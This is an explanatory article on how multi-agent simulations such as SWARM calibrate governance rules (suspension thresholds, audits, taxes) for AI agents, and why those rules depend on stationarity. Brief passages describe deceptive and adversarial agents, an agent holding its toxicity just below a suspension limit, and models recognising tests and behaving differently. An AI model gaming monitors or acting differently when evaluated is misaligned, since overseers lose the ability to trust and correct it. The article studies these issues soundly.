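# Stationarity Assumptions in Multi-Agent Simulations and the Effect of Population Shifts on Governance Rules

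## How simulations are used to set rules for groups of AI agents

A multi-agent simulation is a computer model in which several decision-makers, called agents, act on one another in an artificial environment. In simulations of AI systems, an agent is a program, often one that runs on a language model, and its actions might include proposing a trade, taking on a task or drawing on a shared resource. At each step, some agents act, the software computes the results, and the next step begins from the new state. At the end, researchers can see what happened to each agent and to the group as a whole.

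Anderson reviewed three recent incidents in which AI agents worked together and concluded, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to the groups they form. A designer who has tested every agent separately therefore still has to test how they behave together, and doing this in a simulation is less risky than doing it in a live system.

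Designers also use simulations to choose governance rules, which are rules imposed on a whole population of agents, such as a tax on transactions, a rate of random audits or a threshold for suspending an agent. Most of these rules include numbers that someone has to choose. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for economies of autonomous agents, lists dozens of these numbers with a default and a permitted range for each. An agent may call outside tools 40 times per task by default, but the operator may set the cap anywhere from 5 to 200. The default limit on messages between agents is 120 per task, with a range from 10 to 500.

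In calibration, the designer runs the simulation with different values, keeps the one that gives the best results, and applies it to a real system. The designer can trust that value only if the real agents continue to interact as the simulated ones did, a condition known as the stationarity assumption.

Tuning the simulated world and calibrating a rule are separate steps, and the tuning comes first. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society whose builders began by making it behave like a violent world from an earlier study. They let agents profit from crime, tried gains of one, two and four, and chose four because it was the lowest that produced at least ten crimes per game day. Researchers can test which rule works best only after they have built such a world, and the answer will depend on the choices they made in building it.

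### One cycle of SWARM

SWARM (System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems) is a simulation framework for testing governance rules, and it is small enough that a reader can follow a calibration from start to finish. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) describes runs of 20 epochs with 15 steps each. Within a step, one agent (the initiator) proposes an interaction to another (the counterparty), which accepts or rejects it.

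Every interaction has a true value $v$, which is $+1$ if the interaction is beneficial and $-1$ if it is harmful. In a deployed system nobody would see $v$ directly, so SWARM estimates it from signals that an operator could observe: how far the task progressed, how many rounds of rework it needed, how often a verifier rejected the output, how often an agent misused a tool, and whether the counterparty became more or less engaged. The software combines these into a proxy score $\hat v$ between $-1$ and $+1$:

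$$\hat v = 0.4\,\Delta_{\text{task}} + 0.2\,d_{\text{rework}} + 0.2\,d_{\text{verifier}} + 0.2\,\Delta_{\text{engage}}$$

Task progress gets double weight because it is the only direct measure of the outcome. The rework term is $2 \cdot 0.3^{n} - 1$, where $n$ is the number of rework rounds. It starts at $+1$, drops to $-0.4$ after one round and approaches $-1$ with further rounds. The verifier term averages two penalties of the same form, one for rejections, with 0.4 in place of 0.3, and one for tool misuse, with 0.5.

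Next, SWARM turns the score into a probability that the interaction was beneficial:

$$p = P(v=+1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k\hat v}}, \qquad k = 2$$

Aiersilan and Savitt call $p$ a soft label, in contrast to a hard verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". Take an interaction with task progress of 0.8, no rework, no rejections or misuse and no change in engagement. Its score is 0.72 and its soft label about 0.81. A sloppier interaction, with progress of 0.4, one round of rework and one rejection, scores 0.16 and gets a label of about 0.58. With $k = 2$ the label can never leave the range from 0.12 to 0.88, so even flawless work counts as carrying a 12% chance of harm. (Aiersilan and Savitt describe this conversion as "calibrated", in the statistical sense that a label of 0.8 should be right 80% of the time. They also list among their limitations that nobody has yet checked it against human judgments.)

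The soft label then determines what each party earns. If a beneficial interaction creates a surplus $s^+$, and a harmful one costs the parties $s^-$ and does harm $h$ to the wider system, the expected surplus and expected harm are

$$S = p\,s^+ - (1-p)\,s^-, \qquad E = (1-p)\,h$$

and the payoffs of the initiator $a$ and counterparty $b$ are

$$\pi_a = \theta S - \tau - c_a - \rho_a E + w\,r_a$$
$$\pi_b = (1-\theta) S + \tau - c_b - \rho_b E + w\,r_b$$

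Here $\theta$ is the initiator's share of the surplus (one half in every scenario), and $\tau$ is any payment from initiator to counterparty. The term $c$ includes the costs that governance rules impose, and $\rho$ is the fraction of the harm that an agent has to pay for. The agent's reputation is $r$, with weight $w$.

Rules enter the cycle at this point. Some change the cost of an interaction. Taxes, audit penalties and forfeited deposits add to $c$, while a decay rule shrinks every agent's reputation at the end of each epoch. The circuit breaker instead changes who may take part. According to SWARM's project page, it keeps a running average of $1-p$ for each agent over a sliding window of recent interactions and freezes the agent for a number of epochs when that average passes a threshold. Too many recorded violations also trigger a freeze. Frozen agents are excluded from the interactions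 that follow, which produce new signals and restart the cycle.

### What counts as a good result

To compare settings, a designer needs to score whole runs. SWARM's main safety measure is the toxicity rate, the average probability of harm among the interactions that agents accepted:

$$T = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} (1-p_i)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of accepted interactions. The project page treats anything above 0.3 as a sign of serious problems.

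The second measure is welfare. Aiersilan and Savitt print no formula for it, but their figures fit a plain sum of both parties' payoffs over all accepted interactions:

$$W = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} (\pi_{a,i} + \pi_{b,i})$$

Harm to others lowers this sum only if $\rho$ is above zero, and Aiersilan and Savitt mention a positive $\rho$ for just one of their seven main scenarios. In the others, a harmful interaction can apparently raise welfare. With the payoffs of SWARM's "strict governance" scenario ($s^+ = 2.5$, $s^- = 1.5$, $h = 3$), the sloppy interaction above gives the two parties an expected surplus of 0.82 and does an expected 1.26 of harm to everyone else. Welfare here roughly measures the volume of profitable activity, so a designer has to consider toxicity as well.

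Other simulations measure success differently. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) compares groups of language-model agents that can pass laws with groups that cannot, in a world where they live off a shared resource. The main outcome is whether a group completes every round without losing a single agent to poverty. The "best" setting of a rule therefore depends on which measure of success the designer chooses.

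### The suspension-threshold sweep

A parameter sweep varies one setting across a list of values and holds everything else fixed. Aiersilan and Savitt swept five settings, including the threshold at which the circuit breaker suspends an agent, and ran each value with five seeds. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator. SWARM repeats a run exactly when given the same seed, so using five seeds shows how much the results vary by chance. The results below are averages, with standard deviations across the seeds.

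| Suspension threshold | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.3347 ± 0.0092 | 38.21 ± 3.46 |
| 0.35 | 0.2996 ± 0.0105 | 108.50 ± 12.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.3327 ± 0.0058 | 143.88 ± 11.31 |
| 0.65 | 0.3265 ± 0.0083 | 146.99 ± 11.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.3265 ± 0.0083 | 146.99 ± 11.71 |

Toxicity is lowest at a threshold of 0.35, which Aiersilan and Savitt name as the optimal operating point. The margin over the next-best value is 0.027, between two and three standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be due to the choice of random seeds. However, moving the threshold from 0.65 to 0.35 reduces welfare by 26%, and a designer who cared mostly about activity would have kept the looser threshold.

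The strictest threshold, 0.20, produced the lowest welfare and the highest toxicity of the five. Aiersilan and Savitt describe thresholds below 0.35 as sacrificing welfare "for minimal toxicity gains", but 0.20 brought no gain. A likely reason is that honest agents in their appendix have an average soft label of 0.742, which corresponds to a toxicity of about 0.26. A breaker set at 0.20 would therefore freeze honest agents for ordinary work, while one set at 0.35 would let them keep working and still catch worse behaviour. The results for 0.65 and 0.80 are identical, which suggests that hardly any agent's running toxicity got that high and the breaker had almost no effect.

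If this reading is right, 0.35 works because it falls in a gap between the honest agents' scores and the other agents' scores. Aiersilan and Savitt do not name the population alongside the sweep, but it can be inferred from their results. Their strict-governance scenario has seven agents (three honest, two opportunistic, one deceptive and one adversarial), a tax of 10%, a threshold of 0.35, an audit probability of 25% and a reputation decay factor of 0.85. Its welfare is 108.50 and its toxicity rounds to 0.300, the same as in the 0.35 row above. The tax sweep gives the same two results at 10%, and the audit sweep gives them at 25%. The decay sweep did not include 0.85, but welfare was 107.65 at 0.80 and 109.50 at 0.90, on either side of 108.50. Since runs with the same seeds and settings produce the same results, it is safe to conclude that all four sweeps used this seven-agent mix. It also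 follows that 0.35 was the scenario's original setting, and that the search for a better one was fairly coarse, with no values tested between 0.20 and 0.35 or between 0.35 and 0.50.

### Where stationarity comes in

The seven agents follow scripts. An honest agent's task progress comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and its work almost never needs redoing. For an opportunistic agent, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.4, and its work needs one round of rework on average. The deceptive agent makes almost no real progress but keeps its counterparties engaged, and the adversarial agent's progress is negative. During a run, no agent changes type or leaves permanently, and no new agents join.

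These agents also do not respond to the rules. Aiersilan and Savitt write that their agents treat taxes, freezes and audits as "mere accounting penalties rather than strategic constraints". In the audit sweep, raising the probability of an audit from zero to 50% left toxicity almost unchanged (0.2985 versus 0.2998). The agents' scripts never take penalties into account, so no penalty could deter them, however large. That seems sufficient to explain the result, though Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that the deterrent effect may already have been saturated or that the penalties were too weak. Of the four rules, the circuit breaker had the largest effect on toxicity, and it is the one that works by removing agents, which does not require any of them to behave better.

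Scripts are a reasonable place to start. Scripted runs take little computing power (Aiersilan and Savitt ran their main experiments on a laptop) and are exactly repeatable, and they let a designer attribute a change in the results to the rule alone. However, the sweep takes the agents' behaviour as given. It can find the best threshold for these seven agents behaving in these ways, but it provides no information about any others. SWARM includes agents that use the threshold to guide their behaviour, and scenarios with a larger share of adversaries, but the sweep covered neither.

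The size of the group was fixed too. Researchers at City St George's, University of London, argued in August 2026 that some risks may appear only at particular population sizes, and that current tests miss them because testers do not think to vary the number of agents. The best-known SWARM result, reported by Aiersilan and Savitt, is that strict governance cut welfare by 40% compared with an ungoverned baseline and left toxicity the same. But the baseline had five agents, none adversarial, and its payoffs were different from those in the governed scenario. Some of the difference in results must come from who was in each scenario, and the comparison cannot separate that from the effect of the rules. SWARM's documentation includes a warning not to present simulation results as "ground truth about real systems".

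The same simplification appears in work on very different populations. In *Programmable Participatory Governance*, Montenegro (2026) simulated citizens voting on public proposals. The rule to set was the quorum, the share of eligible people who must take part before a decision counts. Montenegro tested base quorums of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 over 100 rounds of decisions. The citizens were passive, active or strategic, with base participation rates of 0.14, 0.34 and 0.52 respectively, plus some random noise. Montenegro states that they did not interact, remember earlier rounds or update their strategies, although elsewhere in the thesis the passive citizens' rate rises slowly over time, which does not quite fit this description. Montenegro reports that higher quorums came with higher average participation and fewer completed decisions. The higher participation cannot have come from citizens choosing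 to vote because the quorum had risen, since the model gives them no way to make that choice.

Whether a vote reaches quorum depends heavily on the mix of citizen types. If the three types were equally common, average turnout would be one third, enough for a quorum of 0.3 but not 0.4. If two thirds of citizens were passive and the other two types split the remainder equally, turnout would fall to about 0.24, enough for only the lowest quorum. Montenegro accepts that the model needs real participation data from pilot projects before anyone relies on its numbers.

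SWARM's threshold is just as vulnerable to changes in the agents. Suppose its honest agents stayed honest but began to need one round of rework per interaction, perhaps because their operator had switched them to a cheaper language model. By SWARM's formulas, their average toxicity would rise from about 0.26 to about 0.38, and a breaker set at 0.35 would start suspending them even though the rule had not changed.

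## What stationarity means when agents interact

The stationarity assumption requires that whenever a given situation comes up under a given rule, the possible next steps and their probabilities are the same. One such probability is the chance that an honest agent's work will need redoing, which changes if an operator moves the agent to a cheaper language model. Agents can do different things every day, and the toxicity rate can rise and fall, without violating the assumption.

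### The definition

Let $s_t$ be the state of the system at step $t$, meaning everything the designer's description records about it at that moment, such as each agent's reputation and whether the circuit breaker has frozen it. Let $a = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$ be the actions of the $N$ agents, and let $g$ be the governance rule with its settings. Each agent has a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s, g)$, which here means the probability that it takes action $a_i$ in state $s$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a, g)$. The interaction dynamics are stationary if, for every $t$,

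$$P(s_{t+1}=s' \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a,\ g) = T(s' \mid s,a,g)$$
$$P(a_t=a \mid s_t=s,\ g) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(a_i \mid s,g)$$

Nothing on the right-hand side has a time index. Summing over the possible actions gives the probability of going from one state to the next under the rule:

$$P_g(s' \mid s) = \sum_{a} T(s' \mid s,a,g)\prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(a_i \mid s,g)$$

Mathematicians call a process of this form a time-homogeneous Markov chain. *Techniques to Understand Computer Simulations* (Izquierdo et al., 2009) analysed ten well-known social simulations as chains of this type. The word "Markov" also adds the condition that, once you know the present state, the earlier history must not help you predict the next one.

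### Steady dynamics with changing results

One of SWARM's scenarios shows how much results can change while the dynamics stay the same. Aiersilan and Savitt put four honest agents together with four adversarial ones, two of which could adapt. After an early phase of exploitation, the safety mechanisms shut the system down, and every later epoch had zero interactions. The toxicity curve ends there because there were no accepted interactions left to average. The same program ran from the first epoch to the last, but it produced different results because the state had changed.

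It is easy to confuse stationary dynamics with a stationary distribution, which is a set of probabilities $\mu$ over the states that the dynamics leave unchanged:

$$\mu(s') = \sum_s \mu(s)\,P_g(s' \mid s)$$

A simulation that does not start in its stationary distribution usually needs a warm-up period to reach it, and its averages change during that period even though the transition probabilities are constant.

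Statisticians also apply the word "stationary" to a series of measurements. A series is strictly stationary if any stretch of it has the same joint distribution wherever the stretch begins. It is weakly stationary if its mean is constant and the covariance between two measurements depends only on the gap between them. Both properties describe the output, which may not reveal a change in the agents. Suppose two agents do equal amounts of work, one with an average toxicity of 0.26 and the other 0.38, and they swap toxicity levels. The group's average is 0.32 before and after. But a breaker set at 0.35 will now freeze a different agent, and under a rule that relies on past reputation, the agent that is now more toxic will keep its better standing for a while.

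### Cycles and equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent could do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Stationarity does not imply Nash equilibrium, or vice versa, although people often picture a stationary system as one that has settled into such an equilibrium.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied learners that add up what each action would have earned so far and favour the actions with the highest totals, subject to a penalty that discourages them from committing fully to one action. They paired these learners in zero-sum games such as Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time. The learners' long-run averages settle at one half, but in the continuous-time version that the proof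 covers, their actual strategies circle the equilibrium forever and keep returning arbitrarily close to their starting point.

These dynamics are stationary as long as the state includes the learners' running totals, because the equations don't depend explicitly on time. But the steady average is a poor guide for setting rules. If heads stood for a risky trade, an auditor with just enough capacity to review the average number of risky trades would fall behind at every peak of the cycle.

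Conversely, a system can be non-stationary, with transition probabilities that depend on the date, while its equilibrium stays constant. In *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021) analysed games of this kind, in which payoffs vary on a fixed schedule. Their example is two service providers that compete for users in a market whose size changes with the seasons. They proved that the players' average strategies can fail to reach the equilibrium in such games.

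A predictable cycle is easy to account for, however. If behaviour depends on the hour of the day, the designer can add the hour to the state, or observe the system only at the same time each day. Fiez and colleagues observe the system once per period in their proofs, because this turns a time-dependent system into a time-independent one. Both methods work as long as the cycle itself does not change.

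### One system with two outcomes

In an ergodic system, one long run has the same averages as many separate runs, wherever it starts. A system can be stationary without this property, and Izquierdo and colleagues give a small example. Two agents repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each agent's propensity to cooperate moves in steps of 1/16. An agent becomes more likely to repeat an action if the action earns at least what the agent aspires to, and less likely otherwise. In this version, an agent earns less than it aspires to only when it cooperates and its partner defects.

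The pair always ends up with both agents cooperating forever or both defecting forever. If the propensities start at 0.875 and 0.625, the probability of permanent cooperation is 0.635 and that of permanent defection is 0.365. The learning rule never changes, so the dynamics are stationary once the state includes the propensities. But the average across runs is about 64% cooperation, while each run settles at either 100% or 0%. A designer who runs five seeds, the number in SWARM's sweeps, has an 11% chance of seeing only one of the two outcomes.

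If agents occasionally take the wrong action by accident, however, the system has a single long-run distribution, concentrated on mutual defection. One accidental defection is enough to start the unravelling of cooperation because it disappoints the victim and rewards the defector, whereas an accidental act of cooperation among defectors only disappoints the agent that made it.

Populations of language models can also have more than one stable outcome. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), groups of agents settled on one of two names and then kept to it indefinitely. The researchers added agents that always used the other name and measured how many it took to overturn the convention. The share needed ranged from 2% of the population with Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 67% with Llama-2-70b-Chat. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, groups abandoned the weaker name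 without any such agents. These models are old, and *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cautions that simulations with language models are still unreliable. Even so, the spread suggests that a designer cannot assume one model's conventions are as durable as another's.

### Policy invariance

Stationarity compares behaviour at two times under one rule. Policy invariance compares behaviour under two rules:

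$$\pi_i(a_i \mid s, g) = \pi_i(a_i \mid s, g') \quad \text{for all settings } g, g'$$

If an agent keeps its running toxicity just below whatever limit the operator sets, its behaviour is stationary under a limit of 0.35 or 0.50. Policy invariance fails, however, because the behaviour differs between the two limits. Economists call the corresponding objection to policy forecasts the Lucas critique. If an agent's provider instead updates its model every month without regard to the rule, the agent's behaviour changes over time even though it doesn't depend on the rule.

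The scripted agents in SWARM's sweeps do have policy invariance, because they ignore the rules.

### Stationarity depends on what the state includes

Tit-for-tat is a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. An observer who ignored the previous move might see such an agent cooperate 90% of the time one week and 20% the next, and conclude that the agent had changed when only its partner had. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) classifies tit-for-tat as stationary because it depends on past actions and not on the time. Once the state includes the partner's previous move, the probability of cooperation is always one after the partner cooperates and zero after the partner defects.

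The same step works for the learners in the prisoner's dilemma, as long as the state includes their propensities. It works less well for algorithms that learn more slowly as they age, a common design, because the state must then also include the agent's age. If the state can include a clock that never repeats, every process is stationary by definition, because no state occurs twice and there is nothing to compare. The definition is useful only when states recur often enough for a designer to estimate what follows them.

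Switching to a cheaper language model counts as a change in the dynamics if the state leaves out which model each agent runs. If the state includes it, the switch moves the system to a new state under the same dynamics. Neither description helps the designer much if the calibration runs never included the cheaper model, because there are no data on what happens after the switch.

A richer state also needs far more data. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, point out that $N$ agents with ten possible actions each have $10^N$ joint actions, which is ten million for seven agents. Recording past rounds also multiplies the number of possible states. If seven agents each make a yes-or-no choice every round, and the state records the last three rounds, there are $2^{21}$ possible histories, or about 2.1 million. SWARM's sweeps had only 1,500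 steps per setting (five runs of 300). With so little data, a designer has to leave most of the history out of the state, and some of what is left out may later look like drift.

### Why learning agents are a moving target

Reinforcement learning is a way of training an agent by trial and error, using rewards. Its standard methods assume a stationary environment. Q-learning, for example, keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each state, and these estimates provably converge to the right values when a single agent learns in a stationary environment and tries every action often enough. The proof does not carry over when several agents learn at once, because each of them is part of the others' environment. If $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and the rule is fixed, then agent $i$ faces the transition probabilities

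$$P^{\,i}_t(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i,t}(a_{-i} \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

The function $T$ is constant, but the other agents' policies now have a time index, and so the sum has one too.

An agent's expected reward can change even when its own policy and the objective environment stay fixed. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent that always plays rock, the best reply is paper, which wins every round. Suppose the opponent learns from its losses and switches to 20% rock and 80% scissors. Paper now wins 20% of rounds and loses the rest, averaging −0.6 if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. Neither the rules of the game nor the first agent's policy has changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) separates the objective environment from each agent's "perspective environment" for this reason.

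The difficulty disappears if the other agents do not learn. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues explain that opponents with fixed policies leave the environment Markovian even if they choose at random, so single-agent methods are sufficient. Non-stationarity increases with the number of learners, according to Maisonhaute and colleagues, and tends to be worse when the agents use different learning algorithms. This is likely in a live system whose agents come from several companies. The environment of such a system can also change for outside reasons, which *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists alongside learning by other agents as a source of non-stationarity.

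A designer who has the learners' code and internal values can recover stationary dynamics for the whole system by including those values in the state, but an operator who sees only actions cannot, and summary measures are an imperfect substitute. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked the entropy of a Q-learner's choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are, over windows of 200 rounds. A lone learner with a fixed set of options would end up with entropy near zero, but this one did not, because it and another learner kept disturbing each other. The paper adds that such a measurement is not a test of stationarity. An agent that switched from always playing rock to always playing paper, for example, would have zero entropy both before and after the switch.

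### Testing a simulation's output

Modellers can rarely write out the transition probabilities of a large simulation, so they test its output for stationarity instead. One such test is the Wald–Wolfowitz runs test (1940), which assumes very little about the process that generated the data.

To test for stationarity, a modeller takes one long simulation, say 100,000 steps, cuts it into 100 windows and computes the average toxicity in each. A window gets a 1 if its average is above the overall average and a 0 if below. The modeller then counts the unbroken strings of identical digits, called runs. If the true average is constant, and the windows are long enough to be nearly independent, the digits come in random order. With fifty of each digit, the expected number of runs is then 51, with a standard deviation of about 5, while a steady upward trend would produce about two.

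Testing for ergodicity requires a second set of averages, from 100 separate simulations with different seeds, each as long as one window. The modeller merges the two sets, sorts them by size and counts how often the sorted list switches from one set to the other. If every simulation behaves alike, the sets mix and there are many switches. If some simulations settle at a toxicity of 0.25 and others at 0.35, the averages from the single long run bunch together and there are few switches. The modeller has to discard the warm-up period first, or the test will compare the start of the short simulations with the middle of the long run and detect a temporary difference.

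Passing both tests is only limited evidence of stationarity. Each test covers one statistic, so a system can pass a test on average toxicity even if the spread of toxicity quadruples. The simulation may also be too short. Izquierdo and colleagues note that checks can show that a run was too short, but none can show that it was long enough. If agents had a one-in-a-million chance per step of abandoning a convention, a run of 100,000 steps would miss the event 90% of the time.

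Many modellers do not test for ergodicity. Schwartz and Kirstein (2022), in *Time is limited on the road to asymptopia*, observe that work on simulated financial markets often presumes it. They also point out that modellers have only one observed history of the real market to compare with their simulations. The operator of a live agent system also has only one history, and cannot restart the system with a new seed to see what else might have happened.

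The tests' most serious limit for governance rules is that they examine the simulation, not the system it represents. Scripted agents follow the same script at every step, so a simulation like SWARM's has stationary dynamics by construction. Failing a test would indicate a warm-up period or a slow change of state. Passing would be no evidence that real agents will keep behaving like the scripts, or that they would behave the same way if the rule were set differently.

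### Four combinations of agents and rules

*An Adaptive, Data-Integrated Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Explainable and Contestable Policy Design* (Garrone, 2025) sorts simulations by whether the agents learn and whether the rule's settings change during the run. In its abbreviations, P stands for policy (here, the rule), A for agents, C for constant, and V for variable.

| | Agents follow fixed rules | Agents learn |
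|---|---|---|
| **Settings stay fixed** | CPCA | CPVA |
| **Settings change** | VPCA | VPVA |

Agents that learn have an internal state, which they update after each step using the current settings and the payoff they received. In the two regimes with variable policy, an optimiser updates the settings as well:

$$g_{t+1} = G(g_t, \hat J_t, s_t)$$

where $\hat J_t$ is an estimate of how well the system is performing.

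Garrone applies the scheme to emissions policy. Firms that learn reduce their emissions $e$ at every step according to

$$e_{i,t+1} = e_{i,t} - \eta_i\,(g_t + c_t)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the firm's responsiveness, $g_t$ is the tax and $c_t$ is a surcharge that applies when total emissions approach the cap. With a responsiveness of 0.1 and a combined charge of 2, a firm that emits 10 units will reach zero in 50 steps. (The formula has no floor, so emissions would then turn negative.) This is a CPVA case if the tax is constant. Emissions fall throughout, yet the formula contains no clock, and the dynamics are stationary if the state includes each firm's current emissions. An analyst who left emissions out of the state would see behaviour that changed for no visible reason. Firms that do not learn have emissions that depend only on their technology, so a regulator who varies the tax in the VPCA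 regime cannot change how much they emit.

The second application is an electricity grid, where households respond to tariffs according to the same formula. Garrone expects the most complicated behaviour in the VPVA regime, with swings between under-reaction and over-reaction as the grid operator and the households keep adjusting to each other. The paper sets out experiments to compare the four regimes but reports no results from them. It measures performance as an average over the last $K$ steps. This average is defined even if the system never settles, but if the system is still drifting, it describes only those $K$ steps and is a weak basis for choosing a setting to use afterwards.

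SWARM's threshold sweep belongs in the CPCA regime because each run fixes the threshold and the agents follow scripts. A live system that adopted the best-performing threshold would be in the CPVA regime once its agents began to learn, and in the VPVA regime if the operator also kept adjusting the threshold. All four regimes assume that the set of agents stays the same. Aiersilan and Savitt list a similar restriction among SWARM's limitations. Its agents come from a fixed list of known types, while real deployments have a changing mix of agents whose types aren't known in advance.

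## Why a calibrated rule depends on stationarity

A designer who takes a suspension threshold from a simulation and applies it to a live system relies on an argument with four premises:

1. Initial match: when the rule takes effect, the real agents behave as the simulated ones did.
2. Stationarity: the interaction dynamics do not change afterwards.
3. Modelled response: agents react to the rule only in ways that the simulation includes.
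4. Coverage: the simulation runs passed through the situations that will matter in the live system.

If all four hold, the setting that did best in the simulation should be close to the best one in deployment. But any of them can fail while the other three hold.

### Testing the premises

Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, object that designers often judge language-model simulations by whether the agents' conversations sound right, when a plausible transcript can come from the wrong decision process. They add that results can depend on the order in which agents act, what they know at the start and how many of them there are. The choice of language model can matter just as much. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes Emergence World, a simulated town of ten residents that was run several times with different models. All ten residents died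 within four days in the Grok town, while all ten survived in the Gemini town. Everyone also died in the GPT-5-mini town, though with little violence, and three survived in a town with a mixture of models. A rule tuned in the Gemini town would have been wrong for the Grok town from the start.

Aiersilan and Savitt found a smaller mismatch when they replaced SWARM's scripted agents with language models. Agents based on Llama 3.1 8B made 305 proposals, about eight times as many as the scripted agents, although payoffs were nearly the same (0.544 against 0.551). The extra proposals would hardly affect the circuit breaker's running average of toxicity, but they could raise its violation count about eight times as fast.

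Simulated people also behave differently from real ones. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) documents such gaps in several fields. In one trading task, GPT-4 earned a 28% return, while human traders earned 39%. Some of these gaps disappear when the real agents are also language models, because the designer can simulate them with the same model. But Wang and colleagues also point out that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, and that problem would remain.

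No test at launch can establish stationarity, because it would need data that do not exist yet. The best available evidence is that a simulation fitted in one period still worked in the next. Hut and Masoero (2026) report such a result in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* They took 67 past marketing experiments, in which a retailer had shown two versions of an advertisement to randomly chosen customers, and had a language model play 1,000 of the customers in each. The model greatly exaggerated the effects. For 16 of the experiments, they also had the model predict what customers did in the period before the experiment, fitted a function that converted those predictions into the real figures, and applied the function to the model's predictions for the experiment itself. The squared error fell by a factor of about 77, although most of the true effects were small, so shrinking the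 estimates may account for part of the gain. The correction carried over from one period to the next, as stationarity requires. However, it contained no information about how customers respond to a change, because in the earlier period the model was shown only the ordinary advertisement.

The weak point of the modelled-response premise is that data from before a rule exists cannot show how agents will react to it. *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (2026) gives an idea of how much the reaction can matter. It tested the same AI policymaker in two simulated outbreaks. Only policy affected transmission in the first, while in the second people also became more careful when cases rose and relaxed when cases fell. Cases were much lower in the second simulation under every version of the policymaker, and the versions differed less from one another. A designer who had only the first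 simulation would have overestimated how much the choice of version mattered.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a rule that might help under other conditions. When Aiersilan and Savitt made scripted agents pay for a growing share of the harm they caused, toxicity stayed at 0.315 for every share from zero to 100%, while welfare fell from 262 to −68. Alone, that result suggests the charge is useless, but toxicity fell by 34% in a companion experiment that combined the charge with an adaptive acceptance threshold.

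Even a simulation whose agents do respond can get the response wrong for an odd reason. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, show that changing the intervention can change whom a language model is pretending to be. Suppose the model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to a fitness coach. If the coach uses technical language, the model may start to play a serious athlete, and with a more casual coach it may play someone less active. In a real trial, randomisation gives both groups the same mix of hidden traits $X$. In the simulated one, the mix depends on the intervention $A$:

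$$P(X \mid A=1, L) \neq P(X \mid A=0, L)$$

where $L$ stands for the traits that the prompt specifies. Lin and colleagues detect the problem by asking the simulated people about traits that no intervention could alter, such as their race, and checking whether the answers differ between conditions. They found such differences in several families of models. By the same mechanism, a model that reads that it faces weekly audits might begin to play an agent with something to hide. If the live agents run on the same model and read the same text, that is how they will really behave, and it belongs in the simulation. If they do not, it is an artefact.

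Coverage fails when the live system reaches a situation that never occurred in the simulation runs. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* tested groups of five agents in three versions of a shared fishery. When the lake could supply 50 units of fish per round and the agents needed 35, no agent starved in 75% of the groups that could pass laws and 52.5% of the groups that could not. (The difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.) When the lake could supply only 28 units, the figures were 2.5% and zero. A designer who had run only the abundant version would have had no warning of this drop.

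The same study includes a test that was accurate but ran in the wrong state. Before each vote, software tested the proposed law on a copy of the current world and listed the effects. One law would expel a member of the group. When the expulsion took effect at once, the list included the victim's name, and agents approved the law 8% of the time. When the expulsion depended on a condition that the lake had not yet met, the list showed no effects, and approval rose to 55%.

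### A wrong simulation and one that became wrong

Drift occurs when stationarity or the modelled response fails and the live system moves away from a simulation that may once have been right. If the initial match fails, the simulation was wrong from the outset, and the error is not drift.

A simulation that was wrong from the start needs a different repair from one that drift has made wrong. If the live system does not change, the simulation's error is fixed. More data from the live system will reveal it, old data are as useful as new, and a single correction can last. Under drift, old data describe a system that no longer exists, and adding more of them makes the designer more confident in the wrong answer. Any correction will also go out of date if the drift continues.

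To tell the cases apart, an operator needs records from before the rule began, from its first day, and from later. A mismatch between the simulation and the live system on the first day suggests that the simulation was wrong, while a match followed by a growing gap suggests drift. However, agents that react to a rule within minutes can also cause a mismatch on the first day. To check for this, the operator can run the simulation without the rule and compare it with the records from before the rule began. If the two agree, the agents' response probably caused the mismatch.

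### How much a mismatch can cost

For each setting $g$ of the rule, let $J_{\text{sim}}(g)$ be the average payoff in the simulation and $J_{\text{live}}(g)$ the average payoff in the live system. Let $B$ be the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs a run can have. The total variation distance between the two distributions of outcomes $x$ is

$$d_g = \tfrac12 \sum_x \left| P^{\text{sim}}_g(x) - P^{\text{live}}_g(x) \right|$$

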